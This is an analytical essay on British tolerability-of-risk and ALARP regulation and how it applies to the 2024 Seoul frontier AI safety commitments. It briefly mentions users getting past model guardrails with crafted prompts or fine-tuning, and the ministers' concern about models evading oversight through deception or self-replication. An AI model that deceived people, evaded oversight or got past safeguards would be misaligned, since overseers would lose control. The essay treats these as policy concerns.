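# The Seoul intolerable-risk commitments and the tolerability of frontier AI risk

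## What is a tolerability-of-risk structure?

Tolerability of risk (TOR) is the framework British safety regulators use to sort the risks of hazardous work, such as running nuclear reactors or chemical plants, into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. It operates alongside a legal duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator meets that duty when the cost of any further safety measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Operators must therefore keep risks below a ceiling and continue to reduce them even when they are already below it.

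The framework is relevant to artificial intelligence because, around the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies that develop frontier AI (highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones) committed to setting thresholds above which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". British courts, public inquiries and inspectors have worked since the 1940s on what an operator owes once it is below such a limit, and most of the concepts for discussing that question come from them.

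### The duty to reduce risk

The duty is older than the ceiling and comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal had to decide what made a precaution "reasonably practicable". It said the amount of risk must be weighed against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble", needed to avert it. The employer escapes the duty only by showing a gross disproportion between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, still quotes this passage in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) to explain what the duty means.

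Parliament put the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 extends the duty to other people the work may endanger. Regulators use ALARP as shorthand for the statutory words and apply the same test to both.

A duty of this kind sets a goal and lets the operator decide how to meet it. Under a prescriptive rule, the state instead sets a specific requirement, such as a fixed limit on radiation dose. The British government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* restates the principle behind goal-setting law, that those who create risks are responsible for managing them. The operator therefore designs the controls, while the regulator can inspect, advise, refuse permission and prosecute, and a court may ultimately decide whether the operator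 did enough.

The duty also applies before anyone has been harmed. Under ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the October 2025 guide for its inspectors, a risk counts as soon as harm is reasonably foreseeable and within the operator's control or influence.

### Sizewell B and the three regions

Weighing risk against sacrifice determines how much an operator should do to reduce risk, but not whether the remaining risk is low enough. An operator could do everything reasonably practicable and still leave its neighbours in serious danger. Sir Frank Layfield addressed this problem in his 1986 report on the public inquiry he had chaired into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell in Suffolk. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the nuclear regulator, publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk from nuclear power stations.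 He argued that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that the public had too little information to form an opinion.

HSE published its answer in February 1988, invited comments, and revised it after a second inquiry, led by Michael Barnes, into a station at Hinkley Point. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), the revised version, is the founding text of the framework. HSE took the view that the people who bear a risk should share in the final judgement on whether it is tolerable, and it left the weighing of nuclear power's benefits against its risks to Parliament and the public. This was a departure from the view of many experts, who had held that risk figures were too uncertain and too difficult for the public, or that discussing them would only provoke objections.

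HSE distinguished "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People who tolerate a risk are willing to live with it to secure certain benefits, provided they are confident that someone is controlling it properly. They do not regard it as negligible, and they keep it under review and reduce it "still further if and as" they can. An acceptable risk, by contrast, is one that people will take "pretty well as it is".

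HSE then set out the tests that a regulator applies. One is whether the risk is so great, or the outcome so bad, that society must refuse it altogether. Another is whether the risk is already so small that no further precaution is necessary. If the risk falls between the two, the regulator asks whether the operator has reduced it to the lowest practicable level, given the benefits of accepting it and the cost of reducing it further. These tests produce the regions below, shown with the figures for nuclear risk to a member of the public.

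| Region | Risk of death per year to a member of the public | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Urgent reduction; operation continues only in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable (the middle region) | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | A demonstration from the operator that the risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Existing precautions stay in place; inspectors do not usually press for more |

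For workers, the upper line is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the lower line is the same as for the public, 1 in a million. HSE chose these numbers by comparing them with risks people already ran. A yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted; only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots exceeded it. People demand much lower levels for risks that others impose on them, and HSE set the public's upper line ten times lower, which happened to match the average chance of dying in a traffic accident. The lower line was roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home, a risk that doesn't change how people behave. HSE therefore based the lines on a judgement of what British society tolerated around 1990, rather than on a calculation.

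Barnes had proposed a stricter limit, under which nobody living near the new station would face a yearly risk above 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the most that society should tolerate from any large industrial plant, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because a new station could achieve it. Good engineering could therefore reduce the risk to a tenth of what the ceiling allowed, but a ceiling alone gives an operator no reason to do so.

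HSE explained how the two parts fit together using the control of radioactive materials, asbestos and lead. The regulator sets a just tolerable level of exposure that no employer may exceed. It then requires every employer to reduce exposure further, as far as is reasonably practicable, so the law does not let them "stick at" that level. Employers must meet the fixed standard even if doing so would put them out of business, and cost is considered only once they have met it.

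HSE extended the framework from nuclear power to industrial risk in general in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). In June 2025, HSE said on its guidance page for inspectors that it had no intention of changing the principles. ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), uses the same boundaries for workers and the public.

All of these figures measure the risk to one person and leave out the scale of an accident. A plant may expose each of its neighbours to a very small risk and still be capable of killing hundreds of them at once, as well as causing evacuation, ruined land and political shock. HSE called this societal risk. It wrote that, ideally, one would list every possible outcome with its probability and severity and add them up into a total "detriment", but it could not do this and used comparisons instead. After safety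 improvements, the petrochemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames had about a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. The specification for the Thames Barrier required that the chance of a freak tide overtopping it be less than 1 in 1,000 a year. From these HSE inferred that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the most that society would tolerate for a major disaster where it had little choice, and that it might reasonably demand a lower chance where it did have a choice, as with nuclear power. ONR's present thresholds are far stricter. For accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, the ONR draft puts the top of the tolerable region at 1 in 100,000 a year and the bottom at 1 in 10 million.

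### Gross disproportion

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a safety measure is worth taking when its benefit exceeds its cost. The ALARP test instead requires an operator to take the measure unless its cost exceeds its benefit by a large multiple, called the disproportion factor.

The factor grows with the risk. Just below the limit of tolerability, HSE expected operators to make a considerable effort for even a slight reduction in risk. Towards the bottom of the middle region they need to spend proportionately less, and at the lower edge perhaps nothing.

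The right size for the factor is much less settled. No court has given authoritative guidance, and HSE noted in 1992 that neither the regulator nor industry had asked for any, since both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers. The figures in common use are best understood as working conventions. They come from John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, who suggested them at the Sizewell B inquiry. He proposed a factor of up to three for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, about two where the risk is low and around ten where it is high. ONR repeats these numbers in its current guide, and HSE does so in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, although both insist on judging each case separately. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn circular on major chemical hazards, told inspectors that the factor starts at one and may rise to ten, but that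 the path between the two was "still unclear".

Even the word "gross" has been criticised. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes a description of the test, from a 2011 case in the UK's highest court, as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The objection resurfaced when a government taskforce on nuclear regulation reported in November 2025. Regulators still apply the version from *Edwards*.

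The rules on what an operator may count matter as much as the factor. The ONR guide allows an operator to count the cost of buying and installing a measure, the related training, and the profit lost while the plant is shut down. If the work lengthens a shutdown that would have happened anyway, only the extra days count. The operator's ability to pay does not count, and ONR holds small and large companies to the same standard. An operator also may not count risks or costs outside its own undertaking. An ALARP case may not appeal to the national interest, such as the need for "keeping the lights on", and ONR considers that it has no legal authority to weigh such appeals.

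The comparison is also narrow. When the regulator applies the test, it asks whether the additional safety from one more measure justifies the additional cost. It leaves the question of whether a power station's benefits outweigh its dangers to whoever decides that society should run the risk at all.

### A worked example

Suppose a nuclear plant that will run for another 20 years exposes 100 people to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each per year. A new safety system would halve that risk and cost £1 million. Must the operator install it?

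Without the system, the expected number of deaths over the period is

100 people × 20 years × 1/10,000 = 0.2.

Halving the risk prevents 0.1 deaths. To compare this with the cost, the analyst needs a money value for preventing a death. Such values are based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, and are not the price of any particular person's life. HSE used about £1.65 million in 2008, and this example uses £2 million. The benefit is 0.1 × £2 million = £200,000, and the cost is five times that.

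At a disproportion factor of two, the duty stops at £400,000 and the operator does not have to install the system. At a factor of ten, the duty extends to £2 million and the operator must install it. Which factor applies depends on who the 100 people are. If they are members of the public, their risk is at the very top of the middle region, where Locke's factor is around ten, so the operator must act. If they are workers, a risk of 1 in 10,000 is well below their ceiling and the factor is at most three, so the operator may decline.

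If the risk starts at 1 in a million instead, the same halving averts 0.001 deaths, a benefit worth £2,000, so a cost of £1 million is 500 times the benefit. No one has proposed a disproportion factor high enough to require spending that much. But if the measure cost £1,000, its benefit would exceed its cost.

The example leaves out several things that a real analysis would include. The benefits arrive over 20 years while the cost is immediate, so HSE would discount the benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year. That lowers the benefit to about £172,000 and raises the ratio to nearly six, without changing the answer at either factor. Counting avoided evacuation, clean-up and damage would lower the ratio. An error in the estimate of the risk itself would matter much more. If the true risk were ten times lower than the analyst believed, the cost would be 50 times the benefit and the operator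 would not have to make the improvement at either factor. HSE conceded in 1992 that the uncertainties in nuclear cases are usually too large to say precisely whether a design improvement will cost more than it is worth, and it advised varying the assumptions to see how far the conclusion depends on them. Neither regulator accepts a cost-benefit analysis alone as an ALARP argument.

### Good practice and the burden of justification

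Most ALARP decisions do not need this kind of arithmetic, because somebody has faced the same hazard before. The regulator uses the term "relevant good practice" for established controls that it accepts as normally enough to meet the duty. "Good" means good enough to comply, whereas best practice may go further than the law requires, and inspectors should not ordinarily demand it. "Relevant" means that the control suits the circumstances, which takes some judgement when a plant differs from those the control was designed for.

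ONR ranks the sources by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved Codes of Practice, which have a special legal status, come first, followed by published guidance from regulators. Other written standards, including those of international bodies and professional institutes, come third, and unwritten but well-established industry practices come last. The people who write such standards have usually already considered cost and practicability, so an operator who follows a suitable one need not repeat that work.

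Good practice is a regulatory policy that no statute mentions. An operator may choose a different method, but inspectors may ask for evidence that it reduces risk as much as good practice would. New technology, cheaper controls and lessons from accidents change what counts as good practice, and the operator of an old plant must compare that plant with what a new design would have. The operator should close any gap unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety.

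The operator carries the burden of proof throughout. ONR reduces the demonstration to two questions, which are what more could be done to reduce the risk and why it should not be done. The operator has to identify any missing measure and show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate, so an inspector does not have to prove that the measure was worthwhile. A nuclear operator does this in a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the plant is safe to run. ONR wants the search for options to begin with the safest one. It prefers eliminating a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it.

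The approach is harder to apply to new activities, where there is little established good practice. ONR then treats whatever practice exists as a starting point for a fuller analysis from first principles. Rare and severe accidents are harder still, because there is little historical experience from which to estimate them. ONR's 2024 framework describes its usual response, which is to ask for cautious assumptions and several independent lines of argument, so that the safety case does not depend on any one of them. However, overly pessimistic assumptions about a severe accident may lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that no further safety measures are worthwhile. In such cases, using a best estimate can result in a safer plant.

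ONR does not apply the framework to security threats at all. These threats come from an "intelligent adversary" who plans deliberately, and ONR does not think they can be estimated numerically in the way that many safety risks can. For security decisions, it relies on a qualitative assessment of threats, vulnerabilities and consequences.

### The duty applies in every region

The ALARP duty extends beyond the middle band of the framework, but most diagrams suggest that it applies only there. They show a triangle or a column in three bands, with "ALARP" beside the middle one. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe this picture, in which a risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is ALARP. HSE itself encouraged this reading when it wrote in its early account that the regulator need not ask for further improvement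 below the lower line.

ONR now states the law differently. Its October 2025 guide treats the duty to reduce risks to ALARP as separate from the tolerability framework, and operators owe it whatever the size of the risk and whether or not it is tolerable. Two combinations that look impossible on the diagram can therefore occur. A store of old radioactive waste may pose an unacceptable risk even though its operator has done everything reasonably practicable, because shutting the store down would not remove the hazard. And a plant may pose a broadly acceptable risk while its operator breaches the duty by leaving out a cheap precaution that would have reduced the risk further.

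The regulator uses the regions to decide where to focus its attention. Above the upper line, ONR gives a case priority and considers shutting the plant down. In the middle region, inspectors concentrate on whether the operator has shown that the risk is ALARP. Below the lower line, they check that the claimed level of risk is credible and otherwise spend their time elsewhere, which is why ONR (2026) proposes to rename that line the "regulatory focus level". Statute imposes the duty, but the regions are policy, and their numerical lines are not directly binding except for certain radiation dose limits prescribed by law.

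The British upper line is less strict than the word "unacceptable" suggests. A strict intolerable threshold rules out any risk above it, whatever the benefits or the cost of reducing the risk. HSE's version was already qualified, ruling out risks above the line "in any ordinary circumstances". ONR expects new plants not to exceed the line. It lets an existing plant operate above it only if the operator can show that no reasonably practicable way of reducing the risk exists in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce it as soon as possible.

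### Residual risk, risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Discussions of frontier AI also often refer to residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. This risk determines which of the regions above applies. In the worked example, the residual risk with the new system fitted is 1 in 20,000 a year.

A risk threshold is a limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. For example, the British ceiling for the public is a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death for an individual.

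A capability threshold is a limit defined by something a model can do, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Developers use it as a stand-in for risk, which is much harder to measure. Nuclear regulation also uses a stand-in, a worker's radiation dose, because inspectors can measure the dose but not the small increase in the worker's chance of cancer. But radiologists have an accepted scale that relates dose to harm, and a capability threshold needs a comparable account of how a model's abilities translate into the likelihood and severity of an accident or attack.

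## What did companies and governments promise in Seoul?

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after governments first held such a meeting, at Bletchley Park in England. On the first day, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which set out their plan to identify thresholds for severe risk. The two documents differ in what their thresholds mark and in what happens to a model that crosses one, though reporters and researchers have often treated them as a single promise.

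### The companies and their deadline

Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu.ai. Four more joined on 7 February 2025: the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian startup Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. Zhipu.ai had been the only Chinese signatory until then (MLex, 2025).

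Every signatory promised to publish its policy on severe risks, called a safety framework, by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had still not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The pledge was voluntary. The companies accepted no penalty for breaking it and named no outside body to enforce it. They could also change their approach as the science developed, if they made the change public and explained it. The UK Government's press release announcing the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quotes Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety. He welcomed the pledge but added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

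On the day the companies made their commitments, ten countries and the EU signed a separate Seoul Declaration. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the leaders "welcome" their own statement on cooperation in safety science but use the more reserved word "note" for the companies' commitments.

The commitments cover only frontier AI, which the companies define by comparison with "the most advanced models". An earlier British government definition was identical except that it referred to "today's most advanced models". In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) infer from the omission of "today's" that the frontier moves as models improve. On that reading, the commitments can stop covering a model once newer models overtake it, even if it is no safer than before.

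### Assess, set a threshold, mitigate, stop

The pledge has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four form a sequence. The wording here follows AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the original text.

Under paragraph I, companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessments should consider what a model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well its safeguards reduce the risks from foreseeable use and misuse. Where appropriate, they should also take account of tests by independent evaluators or the company's home government.

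In Paragraph II, each company promises to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It then promises to assess whether a model has breached a threshold and to monitor how close the model is to doing so.

Under paragraph III, each company also promises to explain how it will choose and apply mitigations to keep risk within its thresholds. The signatories' examples are modifying how a system behaves and securing unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

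Under paragraph IV, when a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold, the company may continue to develop and deploy it only if the company assesses that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, the company commits, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This last step drew most of the attention. The Associated Press' *AI companies make fresh safety promise at Seoul summit* reported that companies would have to "hit the kill switch" on models whose extreme risks they could not mitigate. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, spoke of thresholds beyond which companies "won't release their models", but the pledge covers development as well as release. The company itself assesses the risk, decides whether its mitigations are adequate, and stops only if it concludes that they are not. The phrase "kill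 switch" is therefore misleading, because it suggests a mechanism that works independently of the company. Bengio was more accurate when he said that companies would halt their models until they could make them safe, since the pledge stops them only while their mitigations fall short.

In the other four paragraphs, companies agree to keep investing in their ability to carry out this sequence and to assign staff and resources to it. They also agree to be open about how they implement it, except where publication would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, and to explain what part outsiders play. Separately, they affirm a list of existing good practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses.

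### Who decides what is intolerable

The surrounding text leaves each company to judge what "would be deemed intolerable", though the phrase itself does not identify who judges. Under the commitments, the company should define its thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including its home government (that of the country where it has its headquarters) "as appropriate", and align them with international agreements that government has joined.

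Input is much weaker than consent, because no government has to approve a threshold, and foreign governments have no guaranteed say even if their citizens would bear much of the risk. HSE, by contrast, had held that the people exposed to a risk should share in the final judgement on whether it is tolerable. The companies promised only to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing risks and whether a framework is adequate, so a company could comply by reporting that the public takes no part.

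Under the commitments, each company should explain how it decided on each threshold and give specific examples of situations in which its models would pose intolerable risk. This makes the thresholds easier to criticise, because outsiders can dispute the assumptions behind them or ask why a case slightly milder than an example is permitted. But the companies didn't specify how detailed the explanations must be, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) later described their thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified.

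Companies may also choose whether to define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors. A threshold based on safeguards could specify how often testers get past a model's refusals. One based on deployment could treat publishing the weights differently from offering access through a service the company controls.

The only condition on a threshold is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached it. Two companies could therefore both comply with thresholds that nobody can compare. In the UK government's announcement, Yi Zeng, director of a Chinese centre on long-term AI, called for interoperable thresholds. Koessler and colleagues found that companies had mostly used capability thresholds and that it was unclear whether these kept risk to an acceptable level. They recommended that companies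 first decide how much risk is too much, then use the answer to help set the capability thresholds. The Seoul commitments allow this method but do not require it.

The companies also left open which dangers count as severe, so people with different concerns could support the text. Beth Barnes, founder of the model-testing organisation METR, welcomed it as an agreement to set "red lines" beyond which development would be unacceptably dangerous without adequate mitigation. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, also welcomed it, but listed misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop among the most pressing concerns.

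### What "unless adequately mitigated" does

Those three words mean that a dangerous capability does not by itself put a model over the threshold. The company compares the threshold with the risk that remains after its safeguards are applied.

Suppose a company sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly chance that its model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack. The commitments contain no such figures. The company estimates the chance without safeguards at 1 in 1,000, ten times its limit. If safeguards would prevent 95% of these attacks, the residual risk is 1 in 20,000 and the company may go ahead. If they would prevent only half, the residual risk is 1 in 2,000 and the company must find better safeguards or hold the model back.

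The result depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If attackers learn to get around them and the safeguards stop only 80% of attacks, the residual risk rises to 1 in 5,000, which puts the model over the limit even though its capabilities have not changed.

The test is harder to apply to a capability threshold. A filter that blocks dangerous requests leaves the underlying capability in place, so the model remains above the threshold however good the filter is. Yet paragraph IV requires the company to keep residual risks "below the thresholds". The most natural way to reconcile the two is to treat the capability threshold as a trigger, so that once a model crosses it, the company must show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. But the threshold then no longer determines how much reduction is enough. That depends on the meaning of "adequately", which the companies did not define.

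*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues that some thresholds for intolerable risk should not take safeguards into account, because users could at the time get around virtually all guardrails with carefully chosen prompts or remove them by fine-tuning (training the model a little further). The argument is most persuasive for models with openly published weights, because anyone can alter such a model and its developer cannot recall it. This problem was relevant in Seoul, where the Technology Innovation Institute used the announcement to reaffirm that it would make its language models open source.

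The argument for ignoring safeguards is less persuasive for a model that a company runs on its own servers, where it can monitor use and withdraw access. Ignoring safeguards there would mean banning a capability even when the company can control it. The signatories chose to count safeguards, since paragraph I has them consider how well their mitigations work. But the paragraph still allows a company to assume that the safeguards on an open-weight model will fail, and a company estimating residual risk honestly would often have to.

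### What the ministers signed

The second text, the ministers' statement, had wide support, with signatories including the United States, Britain, France, Japan, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. China took part in the discussions but did not sign (Landi, 2024, *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*), although a Chinese company had accepted the company pledge the day before.

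The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) addresses thresholds in paragraphs 1.2 to 1.4 and includes a plan for further work in W3, near the end. In paragraph 1.2 the ministers recognise their role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of commercially or publicly available frontier AI, and in promoting credible external evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. They then acknowledge a role, in partnership with companies, civil society, academia and the international community, in identifying thresholds at which the risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". Their criteria for assessing risk overlap with the companies' but also include a model's propensities (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do), the robustness of its safeguards against attack, and its reach.

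The first danger the ministers named was help with chemical or biological weapons. In paragraph 1.3, they said a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using these weapons or their means of delivery. They tied this to existing law, including the conventions on both kinds of weapon and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. They also said that measuring risk may involve measuring dangerous capabilities "in context and without appropriate mitigations", that is, before safeguards are applied.

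Paragraph 1.4 covers the danger that a model might evade human oversight by circumventing safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or replicating and adapting itself without explicit human approval. The ministers were more tentative about this danger and wanted more empirical data on highly agentic models, which pursue tasks with little supervision. But they acknowledged the need to prevent the misuse or misalignment of such models, and gave the capacity for meaningful human oversight as an example of a safeguard.

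In paragraph W3, the ministers said they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia on identifying thresholds and defining the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They had the "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

### "Intolerable" and "severe"

The two texts use similar phrases, but the promises in them are of different kinds.

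| | Companies, 21 May 2024 | Ministers, 22 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Undertaking | To "set out" their own thresholds | To work with others to "identify" thresholds |
| What the threshold marks | The point at which severe risks become intolerable | The point at which risk becomes severe |
| Role of safeguards | Residual risk must stay below the threshold | The threshold refers to risk without appropriate safeguards |
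| Dangers named | None | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight |
| Response when a model crosses it | Mitigate, or do not develop or deploy | None specified |
| Due by the Paris summit | A published safety framework | Proposals for consideration, as an ambition |

The ministers' statement uses the word "severe" but never "intolerable". "Severe" describes how serious a risk is, whereas "intolerable" means that nobody should run it. A severe hazard may be tolerable if it is unlikely enough and well controlled, which is how British regulators treat the possibility of a reactor accident. The companies used both words in their pledge, "severe" for the risks it covers and "intolerable" for the point at which a company may no longer run one of them.

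Donelan drew the same distinction in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release issued at the end of the summit. She said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The countries' thresholds show that a model needs appropriate safeguards, but leave open what should happen if nobody can supply them.

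The ministers did not adopt a rule against running severe risks, and no country promised to stop a model. Still, there is a case for treating the two kinds of threshold as one. If a risk would be severe without appropriate mitigations, presumably nobody should run it without them, and in practice both thresholds might correspond to the same dangerous capability. Koessler and colleagues read both texts as concerned with "unacceptable" risk, which is a fair account of where the ministers were heading.

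The same press release also overstated how much the ministers had settled. It opened by describing countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", although it later correctly described an ambition to develop proposals. The ministers did not call the thresholds "shared", and they hoped only to have proposals to discuss by Paris. In the press, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* went further, announcing that the 27 countries and the EU would "set red lines" and describing the thresholds as points at which risks would be "unacceptable" without safeguards. It also observed that the statement lacked specificity.

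Researchers have repeated the merged version of the two promises. Raman and colleagues quote the companies' promise on intolerable risk and then write that governments intended to define "these thresholds". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) presents both texts as the beginning of work on intolerable risk thresholds and red lines for AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes the companies' frameworks as designed to keep risks to "tolerable levels", a phrase that neither the companies nor the ministers used. The ministers did plan to identify thresholds, but no authoritative set existed by January 2026, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

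## Does an intolerable line imply a duty to reduce risk below it?

An upper limit on risk does not by itself require anyone to reduce a risk that is already below it. That duty would have to come from another rule, and the Seoul commitments contain none that clearly imposes it. Several of their clauses come close, however, and British regulation uses the word "intolerable" within a framework that does include such a duty.

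### One line makes two regions

The company in the earlier example set its threshold at a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that its model would contribute to a mass-casualty attack, and its safeguards brought the risk down to 1 in 20,000. It satisfies paragraph IV because its residual risk stays below the threshold. If it later relaxed its safeguards to save money, so that they stopped 91% of attacks instead of 95%, the risk would nearly double to about 1 in 11,000, but the company would still satisfy paragraph IV.

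Koessler and colleagues describe how thresholds divide risk into tiers. A single threshold creates two tiers, and in the simplest version a company may choose any safety measures it likes, as long as the risk is below the threshold before it proceeds. A second, lower threshold creates a middle tier, but someone still has to decide which rule applies there. The rule could be ALARP, a requirement to use the best available technology, or a requirement to obtain the consent of the people at risk.

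John Rimington, who chaired the HSE working group behind the 1992 tolerability document, later helped to explain the British approach to the Dutch government. In *Application of Risk Based Strategies to Workers Health and Safety Protection*, Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic (2003) write that the regulator defines an upper and a lower boundary, then applies a "dynamic principle (such as ALARP)" to drive risks towards the lower one. They reject as "simplistic and non-dynamic" the idea that a risk can only be acceptable or unacceptable. The Seoul companies promised an upper boundary, but no lower boundary and no principle for driving risks towards it. The missing principle matters more, because a duty like the British one applies at every level of risk and could work without a lower boundary.

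A risk of 1 in 10,001 is hardly better than one of 1 in 9,999, so a company's reason for refusing the higher risk is also a reason to reduce the lower one. This is a good argument for adopting a duty to reduce risk below the line. But having that reason does not mean the company has promised to act on it. The reason also does not settle how much the company should spend on the next improvement, which is what the test of gross disproportion is for.

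### The clauses that come closest

The companies arguably promised more than to stay under a line. They commit to monitoring "how close" a model is to a breach (paragraph II), which would be odd if every risk below the threshold were equally unimportant. They also commit to continually investing in assessing and mitigating risk (paragraph V). Their opening statement affirms a commitment to implement "current best practices", without limiting it to models near a threshold. And they used the word "intolerable", whose opposite in British regulation is "tolerable" rather than "safe". A British inspector would expect much the same monitoring, continual improvement and good practice from an operator in the middle region.

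Each clause commits companies to less than it first appears to. Monitoring how close a model is to a breach gives the company time to prepare for one. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) sets out such a scheme, with a "Yellow Line" below the red one to show that a system is approaching dangerous capabilities. Models need only basic testing until they cross the yellow line, after which more rigorous safeguards apply.

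Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) recount in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed the company's early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks in spring 2025. Google sped up its work on mitigations because, it said, a revision in the next few months might reach the full threshold. Monitoring therefore led Google to act before it reached the line, but the company was preparing for a later model. An ALARP duty would also have required it to ask what more it could reasonably do about the current one.

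A margin of safety also creates no duty to reduce risks that are clearly below the line, because it deals with uncertainty about which side of the line a risk falls on. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds conservatively. They write that a developer, depending on its statistical approach, may compare the limit with either its average estimate of the risk a model adds or the upper end of the estimated range. If the range overlaps the limit, they call for more testing. Suppose the company's best estimate is 1 in 20,000 but its range extends up to 1 in 8,000, which is above the limit of 1 in 10,000. The company should then do more work to find out whether the risk is really below the limit. This would often lead to safer models, but once the whole range is below the limit, the company has no further obligation.

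In Paragraph V, the companies undertake to "identify additional mitigations", but only "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". A company would therefore have to respond if attackers found a new way around a model's safeguards and pushed the risk towards the limit, but it would not have to adopt an inexpensive new filter that halved a risk already below the limit. For British operators, Rimington and colleagues treat new technology as one of the main sources of risk reduction, and under ALARP best practice tends to become the minimum standard as it gets cheaper. The Seoul companies promised only to "contribute to and take into account" emerging best practice.

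The affirmation of current best practices is harder to dismiss, because it applies whatever a model's level of risk. Good practice has the same role in British regulation. Holmes's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, which gives the personal views of an HSE official, starts from the premise that controls must at least implement authoritative good practice, whatever the estimated risk in the particular situation. A factory owner must fit a guard to a machine even after calculating that an accident is unlikely. If the Seoul list had the same force, companies would have real obligations even when risks were below their thresholds.

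The list makes this doubtful. In AGORA's copy of the commitments, the practices include red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses), working towards sharing information, and protecting unreleased weights from thieves and insiders. Companies also affirm that they will encourage outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, and prioritise research on societal risks. The last item, developing AI to help with "the world's greatest challenges", concerns benefits rather than safety. Protecting the weights directly reduces a severe risk. Red-teaming does so only if the company fixes what it finds, and the list doesn't include fixing it.

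The list also has no test for whether a company has done enough. British good practice can satisfy the law because a regulator has accepted it as normally enough. An operator who falls short of it cannot use cost as a defence because, as Rimington and colleagues put it, accepted good practice is almost by definition reasonably practicable. Holmes writes that where no reliable good practice exists, a risk assessment has to determine how far to control the risk. The Seoul companies did not say how much red-teaming is enough, who should judge, or what to do about a danger with no established practice, so a company could run one modest exercise and reasonably claim to have followed the list.

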